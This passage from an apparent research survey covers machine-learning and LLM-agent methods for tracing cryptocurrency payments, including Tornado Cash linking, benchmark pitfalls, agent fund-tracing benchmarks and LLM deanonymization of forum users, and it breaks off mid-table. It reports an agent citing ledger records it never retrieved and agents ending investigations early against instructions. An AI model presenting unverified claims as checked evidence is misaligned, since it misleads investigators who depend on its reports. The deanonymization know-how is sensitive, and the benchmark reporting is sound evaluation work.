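Researchers studying Tornado Cash have a source of known links that Monero lacks. The Ethereum Name Service lets people register readable names, such as alice.eth, for their addresses. If one name has pointed to two addresses, the same person probably owns both.

Béres and colleagues used 129 such pairs to test 12 ways of making embeddings. For each address, they sorted 3,320 others by similarity and checked how high the owner's other address ranked. The best combination of two embeddings yielded 1.6 bits of information, which cuts the number of likely candidates to about a third. This combination did better than comparing the times of day when the addresses were active or the fees they paid. These were ordinary Ethereum addresses, whose owners had not necessarily used a mixer.

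Béres and colleagues then tried the same approach on Tornado Cash. For its smallest pool, assuming that the deposit came less than a day before the withdrawal cut the average number of candidates from 400 to about 12. With this limit, the best learned profiles ranked the right address about fifth on average. A random ordering of 12 candidates would put it sixth or seventh, so most of the narrowing seems to come from the hand-made time limit. The limit also excludes everyone who waited longer. They calculate that counting those people would add 63 places to the average rank.

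*Breaking the Anonymity of Ethereum Mixing Services Using Graph Feature Learning* (Du, Che and colleagues, 2024) presents MixBroker, a graph neural network designed specifically for Tornado Cash. MixBroker scores pairs of addresses, and its known links also came from Ethereum names.

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Ethereum Mixing Services Using Enhanced Graph Structure Learning*, increased the number of known pairs from 103 to 949. Many users withdraw through intermediaries, so only 4,151 accounts had submitted the 138,278 withdrawals in their data. The researchers worked out six patterns of deposit and withdrawal to recover the real users' addresses.

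Their study offers the most direct comparison between rules and learning. The new model had the highest recall and F1 score of the methods tested, while two hand-made rules had slightly higher precision. The rules work well on users who make a specific mistake but miss everyone else. The model covers more people because it can combine weaker clues.

It is unclear how well this applies to other users, because someone who publicly ties two addresses to one name may be less careful than the average Tornado Cash user. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this bias in their data. They also warn that the model's reasoning is hard to inspect, which matters if its errors have legal consequences, and say that an analyst should verify each link.

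### When rules supply the answers

Ethereum names provide only hundreds of known links, so some researchers train models on links that hand-made rules have found. This creates a circular test. Suppose a rule links payments less than an hour apart, and a model trained on those links is also given the payment times. The model can score almost perfectly by learning the one-hour limit, even if many of the links are wrong.

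Hand-made rules can wrongly link addresses that belong to different people. *Correlating Account on Ethereum Mixing Service via Domain-Invariant feature learning* (Che, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an airdrop, in which a project sends free tokens to many people. A rule that links addresses with direct transfers between them could treat the project and a recipient as one person.

In *Tracing Your Account*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested their Tornado Cash model on two sets of labels. The larger set came from rules about unusual fees and the timing of deposits and withdrawals, and the smaller came from Ethereum names.

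| Measure | 16,805 labels from rules | 140 labels from names |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a true pair outscores a false one (AUC) | 97.1% | 84.3% |
| Average of 1 ÷ rank of the true link (MRR) | 91.2% | 68.2% |

If the model had partly relearned the rules, one would expect this drop, but the drop doesn't prove that it did. The second set has less than a hundredth as many labels, and Miao and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the lack of data. Its labels can also be wrong, because the transfer of a name from one address to another is taken as a sign that both have the same owner, when the name may have been sold or given away.

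If a withdrawal has 1,000 possible deposits resembling the false pairs in the test, an AUC of 97.1% means that about 29 wrong deposits would outscore the right one on average, compared with about 157 at an AUC of 84.3%.

*HiLoMix* (Tu, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tries to reduce the effect of wrong labels. Two graph networks process each link in different ways, and training gives less weight to labels that seem doubtful from the networks' outputs. This can help the model learn, but the 4,074 links available for training and testing all came from hand-made rules. If a rule has wrongly joined two people, a model that keeps them apart gets a lower score. The paper says that such labels compromise both training and evaluation, yet it also calls the collection a "ground-truth dataset".

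The same methods can get very different scores in different papers. The two studies share two authors and cover nearly the same period of Tornado Cash, but they report these F1 scores for MixBroker and two general-purpose graph networks:

| Method | Miao and colleagues, labels from rules | Tu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| MixBroker | 47% | 79% |
| GraphSAGE | 66% | 79% |
| GIN | 41% | 79% |
| The paper's own new model | 90% | 84% |

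MixBroker's score differs by 32 percentage points between the two papers, which may both be correct because they use different labels, features and test pairs. The new model in *HiLoMix* beats MixBroker by only five points, and such a small lead in one paper's table is weak evidence that a method is better.

It is also unclear how much the more elaborate designs contribute. In Miao and colleagues' larger test, a random forest using hand-designed features had the second-best F1 score, 82%. *HiLoMix* combines its graph networks with three standard models, including a random forest. When Tu and colleagues removed those three, its F1 score fell from 84% to 74%, below that of every ordinary graph neural network in their comparison.

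Because labeled examples are scarce, Che and colleagues first trained on a related task that has more of them, detecting malicious Bitcoin accounts. They report an F1 score of 97% after training on only ten labeled mixer examples. Miao and colleagues got a lower score with thousands, which again suggests that the tests differ in difficulty.

### One mixer's real records

Police seizures occasionally reveal the links between deposits and payouts that a mixer was meant to hide. *Beyond the Blend* (De Haan, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, used records of these links from Bestmixer, a custodial Bitcoin mixer that authorities shut down in 2019.

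De Haan studied whether a customer's behavior before mixing predicts the kind of behavior that follows, rather than trying to find the exact payout for each deposit. The thesis sorts payouts into five groups by what happened to them in the next 60 days. In three of the groups, the customer split the money among many addresses, moved large sums to a few, or spent it with little redistribution. The other two contain payouts sent straight to a known service and payouts that had not moved.

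A combination of two tree-based models predicted the right group for 48% of 3,693 test cases. The thesis compares this with 20% for a random guess among five groups. Always choosing the largest group, a stricter baseline, would be right 27% of the time.

The practical gain is modest. Suppose an investigator has 1,000 possible payouts, divided among the groups as in the test. Searching only the predicted group would leave about 240 payouts on average, with a 48% chance that the right one is among them. A random selection of 240 would include it 24% of the time. The prediction therefore doubles the investigator's chances, but it is wrong more than half the time.

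The most useful single feature was the amount deposited, which hand-made matching also uses. An investigator would need to know which payments came from the mixer and wait 60 days before classifying them.

The thesis stands out because it tests its predictions against real links, but most of its data comes from customers who used Bestmixer's ordinary website. Customers who connected through Tor may have behaved more carefully.

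### Old answers and new payments

Private cryptocurrencies are designed to hide the links between payments, so few links are known. Researchers have to simulate payments, make their own, wait for a seizure or study people who exposed their own links. In each case, the users they learn from may differ from the users they want to trace.

The patterns a model learns can also go out of date. A model trained on Monero's early rings would learn that the newest coin is usually the real one, which was true until developers changed how wallets choose decoys. Wu and colleagues found that Tornado Cash users mostly dealt with its pools directly in the first year, then switched to intermediary contracts that appeared in early 2021. The switch made deposits and withdrawals harder to match.

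People may also change their behavior because of the research. *Anomalous Cryptocurrency Transaction Detection* (Islam, Islam and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 32 studies on detecting suspicious payments, selected from 450 records. Some reported accuracies above 90%, but few had tested whether their models would still work against someone trying to avoid detection. Machine learning can also help people avoid being traced. De Silva, Guo and colleagues used it in *GuideEnricher* to find privacy mistakes that existing advice for mixer users leaves out.

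The review also found biased datasets and inconsistent measures of success, so researchers often can't compare results from different years to tell whether the field is improving.

### Answers that leak into the training

A test is fair only if the model has had no access to the answers, which can leak in subtle ways. Many studies use the Elliptic dataset to train models that flag criminal Bitcoin payments. It contains 203,769 transactions from 2016 and 2017, 46,564 of them labelled. Its publisher, the tracing company Elliptic, kept the meaning of most features secret. In *The Enemy of Reproducibility is Opacity*, Šafář, Pluskal and colleagues worked out more than 90% of them and found three leaks.

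The least serious problem is that Elliptic scaled every feature using the average and spread of the whole dataset, including the part researchers set aside for testing. The training data therefore contains a little information about the test data.

A more serious leak involves information from later transactions. Many features describe the addresses in a transaction, such as how much money each has received. Elliptic calculated these totals once, at a date after the last transaction in the dataset. If an address received its first payment in January 2016 and 500 more over the next year, the features of the January payment reflect all 501, although nobody checking it at the time could have known about the other 500.

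The third leak is that the same addresses appear in both the training and test data. If a criminal uses one address for ten payments, seven may end up in the training data and three in the test data. All ten have the same address totals and the same label, because Elliptic labeled transactions by sender. A model can classify the three test payments correctly by recognizing the address, which would not help it detect a criminal whose addresses were not in the training data.

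Šafář and colleagues show how these leaks can inflate scores but do not measure by how much. The proposed remedy is to calculate each feature as of the time of the payment and to keep any address used in training out of the test set. Outsiders also can't verify the labels, because Elliptic did not publish the identities behind them.

Elliptic's data covers transparent Bitcoin payments, so the finding does not directly discredit any study of Monero or Tornado Cash. But the same problem can arise in those studies whenever one person's payments appear in both the training and test data, as they probably did in the test on the Lazarus Group's transactions.

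### One true link among a thousand

Even a fair test can give a misleading impression if true links are much more common in it than in practice. Suppose a classifier has 95% sensitivity (another word for recall) and 95% specificity, meaning that it correctly rejects 95% of false links. An investigator applies it to 100,000 candidate links, of which 1 in 1,000 is true:

- Of the 100 true links, it flags 95.
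- Of the 99,900 false links, it flags 5%, or 4,995.

Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms are right, or about 1.9%. In general, if p is the share of candidates that are true,

precision = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)).

The same classifier looks very different depending on p:

| True links among the candidates | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 95% |
| 1 in 10 | 68% |
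| 1 in 100 | 16% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.9% |

Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, does not reveal the problem. In the last case, a program that rejected every candidate would be 99.9% accurate without finding any links.

Borggren and colleagues encountered this effect on the real Monero blockchain. They trained a classifier to recognize payments from ShapeShift, using about 20,000 known examples among 1.7 million transactions. It found 94% of them, but also flagged about a fifth of all other transactions. Since only about 1 in 85 transactions came from ShapeShift, 95% of the flagged transactions were not ShapeShift payments.

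True matches are even rarer for link-finding models. Most of the figures Miao and colleagues give for competing methods imply a test with one false pair for every true pair. For their own model, they report 85% recall, 95% precision and a 17% false-alarm rate. These can't all be right in such a test, because a 17% false-alarm rate would reduce precision to 83%, and 95% precision would require a false-alarm rate of about 5%. With 1,000 candidate deposits for one withdrawal, the higher rate would produce about 173 false alarms and the lower about 46. In both cases, fewer than 2% of the alarms would be correct.

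Such a model could still save an investigator time. Reducing 1,000 candidates to about 50 gives more than four bits of information. If independent evidence has already narrowed the candidates to ten, about two thirds of the alarms from the classifier in the first example would be correct. But a single alarm would be nearly worthless as the only evidence against someone.

If one in 1,000 candidate links is real, that classifier would have to reject more than 99.9% of false links for half of its alarms to be right. A narrow hand-made rule can come closer to this than a model that scores every pair. Two strangers will rarely choose the same odd fee, so a rule that looks for matching odd fees raises few false alarms even among thousands of candidates. But narrow rules miss many links. Address reuse and direct transfers, the more reliable rules that Cristodaro and colleagues applied, leave about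 nine in ten withdrawals unlinked.

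## How well do language-model agents follow funds?

An agent is a language model that chooses and runs its own queries over many steps. Starting from an address that holds stolen money, it can look up where the coins went, pick the next address to examine and write a report. Agents do this reasonably well on transparent ledgers such as Ethereum's and Bitcoin's, but in the most careful comparison so far, a simple program without a language model found more of the money's path.

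The four main benchmarks all use transparent ledgers, and none tests whether an agent can pick out the real coin in a Monero ring or follow a payment through Zcash's shielded pool. ABF-Bench, the strictest of the four, treats a deposit into a mixer as the end of the trail and excludes guesses about which withdrawal belongs to which deposit. The scores are therefore at most indirect evidence of how well agents can trace hidden payments.

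In this section, deanonymization means linking a payment to its source or destination address, not to a person. Most of the links are already visible on the ledger, and the difficulty is finding the right ones among thousands or millions of records.

### Following 100 stolen coins

An investigation of an invented theft might go like this:

1. The agent receives address T, which holds 100 stolen coins, and a limited number of queries.
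2. It looks up T's outgoing payments and finds 60 coins sent to U and 40 to V.
3. It examines U, which exchanged its 60 coins for another currency. The proceeds arrived at W.
4. It examines W, which forwards everything to a large wallet that thousands of other addresses also pay into. W is probably a customer's deposit address at an exchange, so the agent stops there.
5. It returns to V, which paid its 40 coins into a mixer, and stops again.
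6. It submits a report of four movements, citing the ledger record for each.

The agent makes its two most important decisions in steps 4 and 5. If it had continued past W, it would have followed the pooled money of the exchange's other customers. If it had submitted its report without returning to V, it would have missed the mixer. Real thieves split money far more often than this, so an agent always has unexamined branches and has to decide when to give up on them.

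A breadth-first program examines every address one payment away from T, then every address two payments away, and so on until it runs out of addresses or queries. It doesn't prioritize branches that look promising.

### ABF-Bench

*ABF-Bench* (Yu, Geng and Knottenbelt, 2026) has 33 tasks built from the February 2025 theft from the exchange Bybit, and uses 31 of them to compare agents with simpler programs. These 31 tasks cover up to 90 days of movements across Ethereum and Bitcoin, with 20 to 107 movements to find in each. The query limit is about twice what someone who already knew the answer would need.

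One program checks every reported movement against the records the agent cites. Another counts how many of the movements in a hidden answer key the agent found. The key generally stops where stolen coins mix with other money, because the ledger alone does not show whose coins moved on. This makes the answers checkable, but it leaves out the parts of the case where an investigator would need the most judgment.

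The researchers tested three agents. They built one by giving OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a notebook for confirmed findings, open leads and other observations, along with five short rules for investigating. The other two were general-purpose coding agents, OpenAI's Codex running the same model and Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 4.8. The researchers also wrote three programs that differ only in the order in which they examine addresses.

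| Method | Movements recovered | Reported movements that are in the answer key | Query budget used | Model cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose-built agent | 75% | 92% | 47% | $9.40 |
| Codex | 47% | 92% | 33% | $2.70 |
| Claude Code | 10% | 87% | 16% | $6.50 |
| Breadth-first program | 88% | 78% | 92% | None |
| Depth-first program | 77% | 78% | 87% | None |
| Largest-payment-first program | 54% | 63% | 88% | None |

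The purpose-built agent and Codex used the same model at the same setting, so the 28-point gap between them comes from the software around the model. The purpose-built agent beat the breadth-first program on only seven of the 31 tasks.

The program's advantage is real, but it depends on rules that somebody had to write for recognizing currency exchanges and transfers between blockchains. It would need new rules for services it doesn't cover, whereas an agent can try to work out an unfamiliar service from its records. The answer key also comes from fixed rules, which may favor a rule-based program.

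### Agents stop too early

The purpose-built agent submitted its reports with more than half its queries unused. Codex did not examine further payments, on the grounds that this would use too much of its budget, although two thirds of the budget remained. Claude Code ended one task as complete after 17 of 428 possible queries.

The purpose-built agent never examined branches containing a quarter of all the movements, and those movements account for nearly everything it missed. Codex never examined branches containing more than half of them. Yu and colleagues did not measure how much the agents would have found if they had continued.

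Low recall was more strongly associated with wide splits than with long trails. The purpose-built agent's recall had a correlation of −0.66 with the largest number of branches leaving a single holding, and of −0.41 with the total number of movements. An agent that looks at only five of 28 branches misses everything downstream of the other 23.

Agents were better than the programs at choosing where to look first. After a quarter of the budget, the purpose-built agent had retrieved the evidence for 39% of the movements, compared with 35% for the best of the three programs, picked separately for each task with hindsight. The programs took the lead after 54% of the budget. Finding evidence early could be valuable while there is still time to freeze the money. For a complete account of a theft, it matters more to keep searching, which ordinary software does well.

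One remedy might be to have the agent delegate exhaustive searching to a program and interpret the results, but ABF-Bench did not test this combination.

### Recognizing an exchange from its behavior

The agents' clearest advantage was in spotting custodial services, such as exchanges, which hold their customers' coins in common wallets. The tasks named some of these services but left others, such as W in the invented theft, for the agent to recognize. The purpose-built agent stopped at 89% of the unnamed services whose outgoing payments it had listed and could have followed. The other agents stopped at three quarters or more of theirs, and the three programs stopped at none of theirs.

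The result was zero because the researchers wrote the programs without a rule for recognizing an unnamed service. A programmer could add one, though a rule that works for one exchange may fail for another. Without one, the breadth-first program reported 367 movements beyond these services. These were real payments, but they could have been moving any customer's money. They are the main reason only 78% of the program's reported movements were in the answer key.

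The program still reached more of the payments into unnamed services, 87% compared with the agent's 63%. To learn which exchange to ask for a customer's name, an investigator must both find the payment and recognize that the recipient is an exchange, and neither method was better at both.

### Evidence that Claude Code never opened

Claude Code's 10% result mostly reflects a failure to follow an instruction rather than a failure to follow money. Every task required the agents to cite only records they had retrieved, but in 29 of its 31 runs, Claude Code cited records it had not opened. It had usually seen them only as entries in a list.

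Most of these citations did support its claims. If they counted, its recall would be 54%, slightly above Codex's. Yu and colleagues suspect that the model filled in the missing contents from what it had memorized about the case.

Whether an agent retrieved the evidence for a claim matters in an investigation even if the claim is correct. Under the lenient count, 95% of the operations Claude Code reported passed the check, but only 23% would pass if the agent also had to retrieve the evidence for them. Someone relying on the report would not know which claims the agent had verified. Codex reported operations without retrieving the evidence only three times, and the purpose-built agent never did.

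### The same theft at full size

ABF-Bench split the Bybit theft into manageable pieces, while *AMLBench* (Fu, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) asked an agent to reconstruct the whole case, along with 23 others from 2018 to 2025. The dataset contains 5.05 million Ethereum transfers. In each case, the agent starts from a few known transfers, sometimes including one from later in the trail, and has up to 50 rounds of queries. It then submits a list of the transfers it considers relevant, which the researchers compare with labels from two earlier studies.

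With OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the agent had a mean precision of 81% and a mean recall of 60%. It used 1.73 million tokens per case on average (a token is a word or part of a word that the model reads or writes). The averages conceal very different results:

| Case | Transfers available | Relevant transfers | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCX | 145 | 129 | 100% | 87% |
| BadgerDAO | 252 | 189 | 17% | 0.5% |
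| Bitpoint | 7,439 | 52 | 8% | 94% |
| AscendEX | 28,991 | 1,389 | 96% | 70% |
| PlusToken | 64,747 | 48,074 | 100% | 1.9% |
| Upbit | 2,303,765 | 431,719 | 85% | 0.4% |
| Bybit | 2,616,736 | 199,518 | 94% | 1.0% |
| Mean of all 24 cases | | | 81% | 60% |

The most impressive result in the table is for AscendEX, where 96% of the transfers the agent submitted were relevant, although only 5% of those available were. In the BadgerDAO case, the agent's queries returned every relevant transfer, but it submitted only six transfers, and the only correct one was the one it had been given at the start.

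In the three largest cases, nearly everything the agent submitted was right, but it found less than 2% of the relevant transfers, and its queries had returned less than 2.5% of them. The test format makes such cases especially hard because none of the eight available operations lets the agent run a program over the records, and the agent has to list each transfer in its answer. An investigator facing 431,719 relevant transfers would probably not do this by hand.

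Agents recovered 75% of the movements in one Bybit benchmark and 1% in another because the tasks differed in size. The first required agents to find at most 107 movements at a time, and the second required nearly 200,000 transfers. Neither percentage is the share of the stolen money that an agent can trace.

AMLBench does not compare its agent with a simple program, but the published counts allow a rough comparison. A program that submitted every available transfer would have had a recall of 100%, a mean precision of 47% and a mean F1 score (which combines the two) of 58%, the same mean F1 as the agent. In two cases, the agent itself submitted all or nearly all of the available transfers (32 of 32 and 333 of 334).

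The agent's reports would still be more useful, because far more of their claims are right. The trivial program does well only because researchers had already gathered records around each theft. In 14 of the 24 cases, more than half of the available transfers were relevant. Submitting every transfer on the full Ethereum ledger would be useless.

Some of the agent's apparent misses may be reasonable. In the Lendf.Me case, it left out 193 relevant transfers that it had seen, but 192 of them moved no money. In another case, it excluded payments because the stolen funds had mixed with others and it could not confirm the connection. ABF-Bench's rules would often require an agent to stop in that situation, but AMLBench counts any omitted labeled transfer as a miss.

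Results for a single case are also unreliable, since Fu and colleagues ran each of the 24 cases only once in the main test. When they repeated the SpankChain case, two runs found the same 30 relevant transfers, but one added 18 others and scored an F1 of 71%, while the other scored 90%. In ABF-Bench, recall typically differed by almost 20 percentage points between runs of the same task, although the average over all tasks hardly changed.

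### When does an agent beat older methods?

*CryptoFlowBench* (He, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents the best case for agents. The benchmark draws on public reports of 22 incidents involving Ethereum. Of its 39,184 questions, 98% are only about whether a particular transaction exists. The evidence on tracing comes from two much smaller tests.

The first has 51 tasks and supplies a starting address. At each step, the method must decide whether to follow a payment, inspect it further, ignore it or stop. The second has 22 tasks and supplies no trusted starting point, so the method has to find where the suspicious flow begins in a graph full of unrelated payments. The researchers also scored the second test with the starting point supplied. The table gives F1 scores:

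| Method | Path from a known start | Start unknown | Second test, start supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with Qwen3.6-27B | 73% | 38% | 31% |
| The same agent with classifiers as tools | 63% | 18% | 27% |
| Agent with DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54% | 21% | 20% |
| Agent with DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 20% | 9% | 9% |
| Logistic regression | 43% | 30% | 57% |
| Random forest | 38% | 31% | 59% |
| First in, first out | 34% | 22% | 23% |

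On the first test, the best agent beat every older method by at least 30 percentage points. It also followed the trail past its proper end much less often than first-in-first-out matching or the two classifiers. A classifier scores each payment separately, so one early mistake can send it down the wrong branch, whereas an agent can go back after checking where the branch leads.

The second test is less favorable to the agent. Its lead over the random forest is small for a test with 22 tasks, and the random forest did almost twice as well when given the right starting point. The agent did worse when given the starting point than when it had to find one, though this may be noise.

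These results do not contradict ABF-Bench, because He and colleagues did not include a breadth-first program of the same kind. Most of their rule-based methods divide stolen value among later payments by a fixed formula. Beating those formulas does not show that an agent would beat an exhaustive search with good stopping rules.

Results varied greatly between models, partly because models differed in how reliably they followed the answer format and the rules for using tools. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave a correctly structured answer in only 32% of the path tasks and followed the tool rules in 10%. Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small open model, did so in 100% and 98%, respectively.

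With access to classifiers, the agent completed 76% of paths instead of 67%, but it also followed more irrelevant payments, and its F1 score fell in both tests. Adding an established method to an agent may not improve it, which is a reason to test the combination of agent and exhaustive search before relying on it.

### Matching swaps between blockchains

The agents above mostly follow links that the ledger records. *LOCARD* (Yu and Knottenbelt, 2026) has to infer a link from times and amounts, much as the ShapeShift researchers did in 2019. Its task is the closest of the four to matching deposits with withdrawals.

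The test uses THORChain, a service that exchanges coins between blockchains. Its published records provide the correct answers. Given a payout on one blockchain, the system has to find the matching deposit on another. It first keeps only deposits made shortly before the payout, then checks which of them had a plausible value given the exchange rates at the time. One agent plans the work, a second runs the searches and a third checks the results. All three use GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

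Yu and Knottenbelt tested 1,200 swaps, 100 for each direction between Bitcoin, Ethereum, Dogecoin and Litecoin. They compared the agents with a script that applies the same rules directly:

| | Agents | Script |
|---|---|---|
| True deposit among the candidates | 1,170 of 1,200 | 1,175 of 1,200 |
| True deposit ranked first | 305 of 1,200 | 306 of 1,200 |

The agents did almost exactly as well as the script, but each trace took one to two minutes, required about 22 calls to the language model, and cost around $0.20. Yu and Knottenbelt say the experiment shows that agents can follow the rules faithfully, but not that they improve on them.

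The recall of nearly 98% means only that the right deposit was somewhere on the list that often. The first choice was right only about a quarter of the time. For swaps from Ethereum to Bitcoin, the route that the Bybit thieves used, it was right in 4 cases out of 100. The test was also easier than tracing ordinary traffic, because it included only fairly large swaps that finished within 30 minutes.

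A small case study used five Bitcoin payments from the Bybit theft. The agents looked for possible matching deposits on Ethereum, traced the funding of each one backward and searched for addresses that several trails shared. They found one address behind all five. Five separate mistakes are unlikely to lead to the same obscure address, so a shared address can strengthen weak evidence about single payments. But an exchange or other busy service may fund many unrelated people, so a shared address doesn't always mean a shared owner. One chosen example can't show how often unrelated payments would lead to the same address.

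### Famous cases and newer models

The Bybit theft appears in all four studies. The press reported it, the FBI published addresses connected with it, and analysts wrote about where the money went. A language model's training data may include all of this.

ABF-Bench removed the names of Bybit and Lazarus, the North Korean group blamed for the theft, from the material its agents received. Claude Code still named the incident in 21 of 31 transcripts. Codex did so in 2 of 33 and the purpose-built agent in none, but a model can use memorized information without mentioning it. The agents' main advantage over the programs was recognizing the unnamed exchanges, and Yu and colleagues warn that knowledge of the incident may have helped them do so.

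Memorized training data could also inflate the agents' scores on CryptoFlowBench. He and colleagues tested each trained classifier only on incidents that were absent from its training data. This is hard to do with a language model, which may have been trained on the reports the researchers used to build the answers.

Memorization alone can't explain all of the agents' results. A model is unlikely to have memorized thousands of individual transfers, and GPT-6 Astra's recall on the full Bybit case was only 1%. Memorization is more likely to help with a few well-known addresses or the general route the money took. A better test would use a theft that happened after the model's training ended. For current models, the theft of $6.3 billion from Binance in October 2026 might qualify.

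Stronger models have also come out since those tested in ABF-Bench, so its results are best read as a floor for what current agents could do. Codex's 47% recall is a poor guide to their ability, especially since a better design around the same model raised recall to 75%.

AMLBench gives some idea of how newer models differ from older ones. Fu and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra and three versions of the earlier GPT-5.6 on the Bybit case, three times each. All four models saw only about 1% to 2% of the relevant transfers. Astra's answers included 52% of the transfers it saw, while the GPT-5.6 models' answers included less than 5%. The newer model was much better at keeping and reporting what it had found, but no better at exploring the case. On the small Uranium Finance case, all four scored about 98%, which left little room for improvement.

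Early stopping also remained a problem. In the Upbit case, GPT-6 Astra ended its investigation after 34 of the 50 rounds, despite explicit instructions not to stop while promising branches remained. It had seen 0.6% of the relevant transfers. Better models or software may fix this, since the missing records are public and a simple program can already fetch them.

### What tracing companies report

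Companies that sell tracing services have moved quickly to offer agents. Chainalysis, one of the largest, announced its "blockchain intelligence agents" in March 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Chainalysis Puts AI on the Crypto Crime Beat*. The company describes two modes, according to Traders Union's *Chainalysis launches AI agents to expand blockchain analytics capabilities*. One follows a fixed procedure that always gives the same result for the same inputs, and the other explores more freely. Both are supposed to record what data the agent used and how it reached its decisions. If the records are complete, a reviewer could use them to catch an agent citing a source it hadn't read, as Claude Code did.

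In November, Chainalysis released a limited preview of Chain, which lets agents search all its tracing data in one place. *AI Cops Are Now Tracking Crypto Transactions Through the Dystopian Blockchain Panopticon* (Torpey, 2026) reports the company's account of its use after the Binance theft. The stolen coins had spread over tens of thousands of addresses and nearly a dozen blockchains. Investigators asked Chain to find the matching transfers between blockchains instead of searching each blockchain themselves.

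This is the most specific example of commercial use, and it is plausible because LOCARD's agents performed a similar task with a much older model. However, the account comes from the seller and quotes an unnamed employee. It shows that Chainalysis used the tool but does not establish how many matches were right or how much the agent added to the company's existing software.

The claims about speed are weaker evidence. Chainalysis advertises that work that took days now takes minutes. A customer, the payments company MoonPay, says that Chain cut an investigation from 45 minutes to 5. This is a single example from a testimonial, with no indication of how often the faster result was correct.

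Other companies offer similar tools. Torpey lists an assistant that TRM Labs launched in March, an agent from Elliptic in September and a preview from Crystal Intelligence in November. TRM Labs also markets an investigation platform called Ardence, which it says combines intelligence from more than 60 partners.

There is firmer evidence of demand. In July 2026, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement awarded TRM Labs a $94.7 million contract for tracing software and support. Before the award, the agency had asked vendors how they could use AI agents to retrieve data and work out which addresses belong together. The agency was willing to pay for tracing and interested in agents, but neither fact shows how well agents work.

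ABF-Bench's agents had to infer from behavior that an address belonged to an exchange. A commercial agent may be able to look this up, since Chainalysis says it has identified more than 180,000 businesses and other entities behind blockchain addresses. A commercial agent could therefore do much better on the same case, but largely because of the database, which investigators could already search without an agent.

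## Do agents make hidden payments cheaper to trace?

Agents can make it cheaper to gather evidence about the people behind hidden payments, but no published study appears to show them extracting more information from a private ledger than existing statistical methods do. The strongest evidence for the lower cost comes from a February 2026 study in which language models identified the owners of online accounts for a few dollars each. The study did not involve wallets or payments, so any saving in tracing hidden payments is an inference.

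In this section, deanonymization means linking a hidden payment to its source or to a real person. In the study of online accounts, it means linking an account to a real person or to another account.

### What an investigator pays for

An investigator trying to find out who paid a merchant in Monero needs expertise to judge which records could help, labor to read them, and access to data that the merchant or an exchange may hold. They also need ground truth to measure how often their method is right, and they have to check its answer before acting on it.

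| Cost | Published evidence that agents lower it | What is inference |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Some: on transparent ledgers, agents recognized exchanges without a rule written for the purpose | A beginner with an agent could do a specialist's work |
| Labor | Strong for reading and comparing text; mixed for following visible payments, where a simple program found more | The savings carry over to hidden payments |
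| Data access | Some for facts scattered across the public web; none for private records | Better leads help investigators decide whose records to request |
| Ground truth | None | Agents could find more people who have disclosed their own payments |
| Checking the answer | Some on transparent ledgers, where agents can cite records | Agents could also check evidence from outside a private ledger |

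The entry on expertise rests on limited evidence. The benchmarks tested tracing agents working without a person, and none compared beginners using an agent with beginners using ordinary tools.

Even with an agent, getting an exchange's customer records requires the exchange's cooperation, a court order or a leak. An agent may help work out which exchange to ask.

Ground truth is the hardest expense to reduce, because an agent can guess the sources of thousands of Monero payments for little money but can't supply the known cases needed to check those guesses. Checking a single answer is also much easier on a transparent ledger than on Monero. Anyone can look up whether address T paid address U on a transparent ledger, but nobody can use public records to check an agent's claim that a Monero payment spent the fourth coin in its ring.

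### Why a better guesser may not guess better

Consider again the ring of four coins whose ages make one coin 52% likely to be the real one, two others 20% likely each and the last 8% likely. The best strategy is to pick the first coin, which succeeds 52% of the time. A more intelligent observer with the same information can do no better. In general, for any body of evidence,

best possible success rate = average over all rings of maxᵢ P(coin i is real | evidence).

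No guesser can beat this rate, though a poor one may fall short of it. The limit holds because no calculation on a set of data can add information about where the data came from, a principle known in information theory as the data-processing inequality.

Guesses based on coin ages in Monero's present rings are estimated to succeed at most once in about 4.2 tries. If that estimate is correct, a far more capable model using only the ages could work faster and avoid mistakes, but it could not beat this limit, because the ages don't contain enough information to guess correctly more often.

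The limit of 1 in 4.2 applies only to coin ages, not to everything on the ledger. Monero's ten-block wallet bug left a revealing pattern in public view for about four years before anyone noticed it. A capable agent might spot such a pattern sooner. Other clues of this kind may remain, although each one that developers fix leaves fewer for new payments.

New evidence can greatly raise the success rate. Suppose the most likely coin in a ring has a 24% chance of being the real one, or odds of 24 to 76. The investigator already suspects the coin's owner and finds a forum post in which the suspect seems to mention the purchase. If such a post is 20 times as likely to exist when the coin is the real one as when it isn't, the odds become 480 to 76, which is an 86% chance. If it is only three times as likely, the chance rises to 49%.

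A moderately good clue therefore helps tracing more than any improvement in guessing from ages. People who expect agents to matter for hidden payments can accept this limit and still argue that agents make such clues easy to find.

### Finding the person behind an account

The main evidence for this answer comes from *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026). The researchers first tested an agent that could search the whole web. Their subjects were 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. The researchers removed the links and other direct identifiers, then gave the agent a summary of what remained.

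The agent named 226 of the 338 people correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, a precision of 90%. When it did not find the right name, it usually declined to guess. Each profile cost between $1 and $4 to investigate, or between $1.50 and $6 per correct name.

The agent did less well on two smaller groups from Reddit. It found 13 of 25 academics, with 72% precision, and 9 of 36 people who had posted about their careers, with 90% precision. Many of the career posts covered common topics in software engineering and revealed little about the writer.

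For larger tests, Lermen and colleagues used a fixed set of candidates instead of the web and divided the work into four stages:

1. Extract: a language model summarizes what each person's writing reveals, such as their profession, city and interests.
2. Search: a program turns the summaries into embeddings and finds the candidates whose embeddings are most similar.
3. Reason: language models compare the closest candidates in detail and choose one or none.
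4. Calibrate: each proposed match receives a confidence score. Accepting only high scores gives fewer matches but makes them more reliable.

The researchers used this method to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to a pool of about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. For comparison, they adapted a method from 2008 that had matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public movie reviews. The table shows how many of the true matches each method found at three levels of precision:

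| Method | Recall at 90% precision | At 98% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
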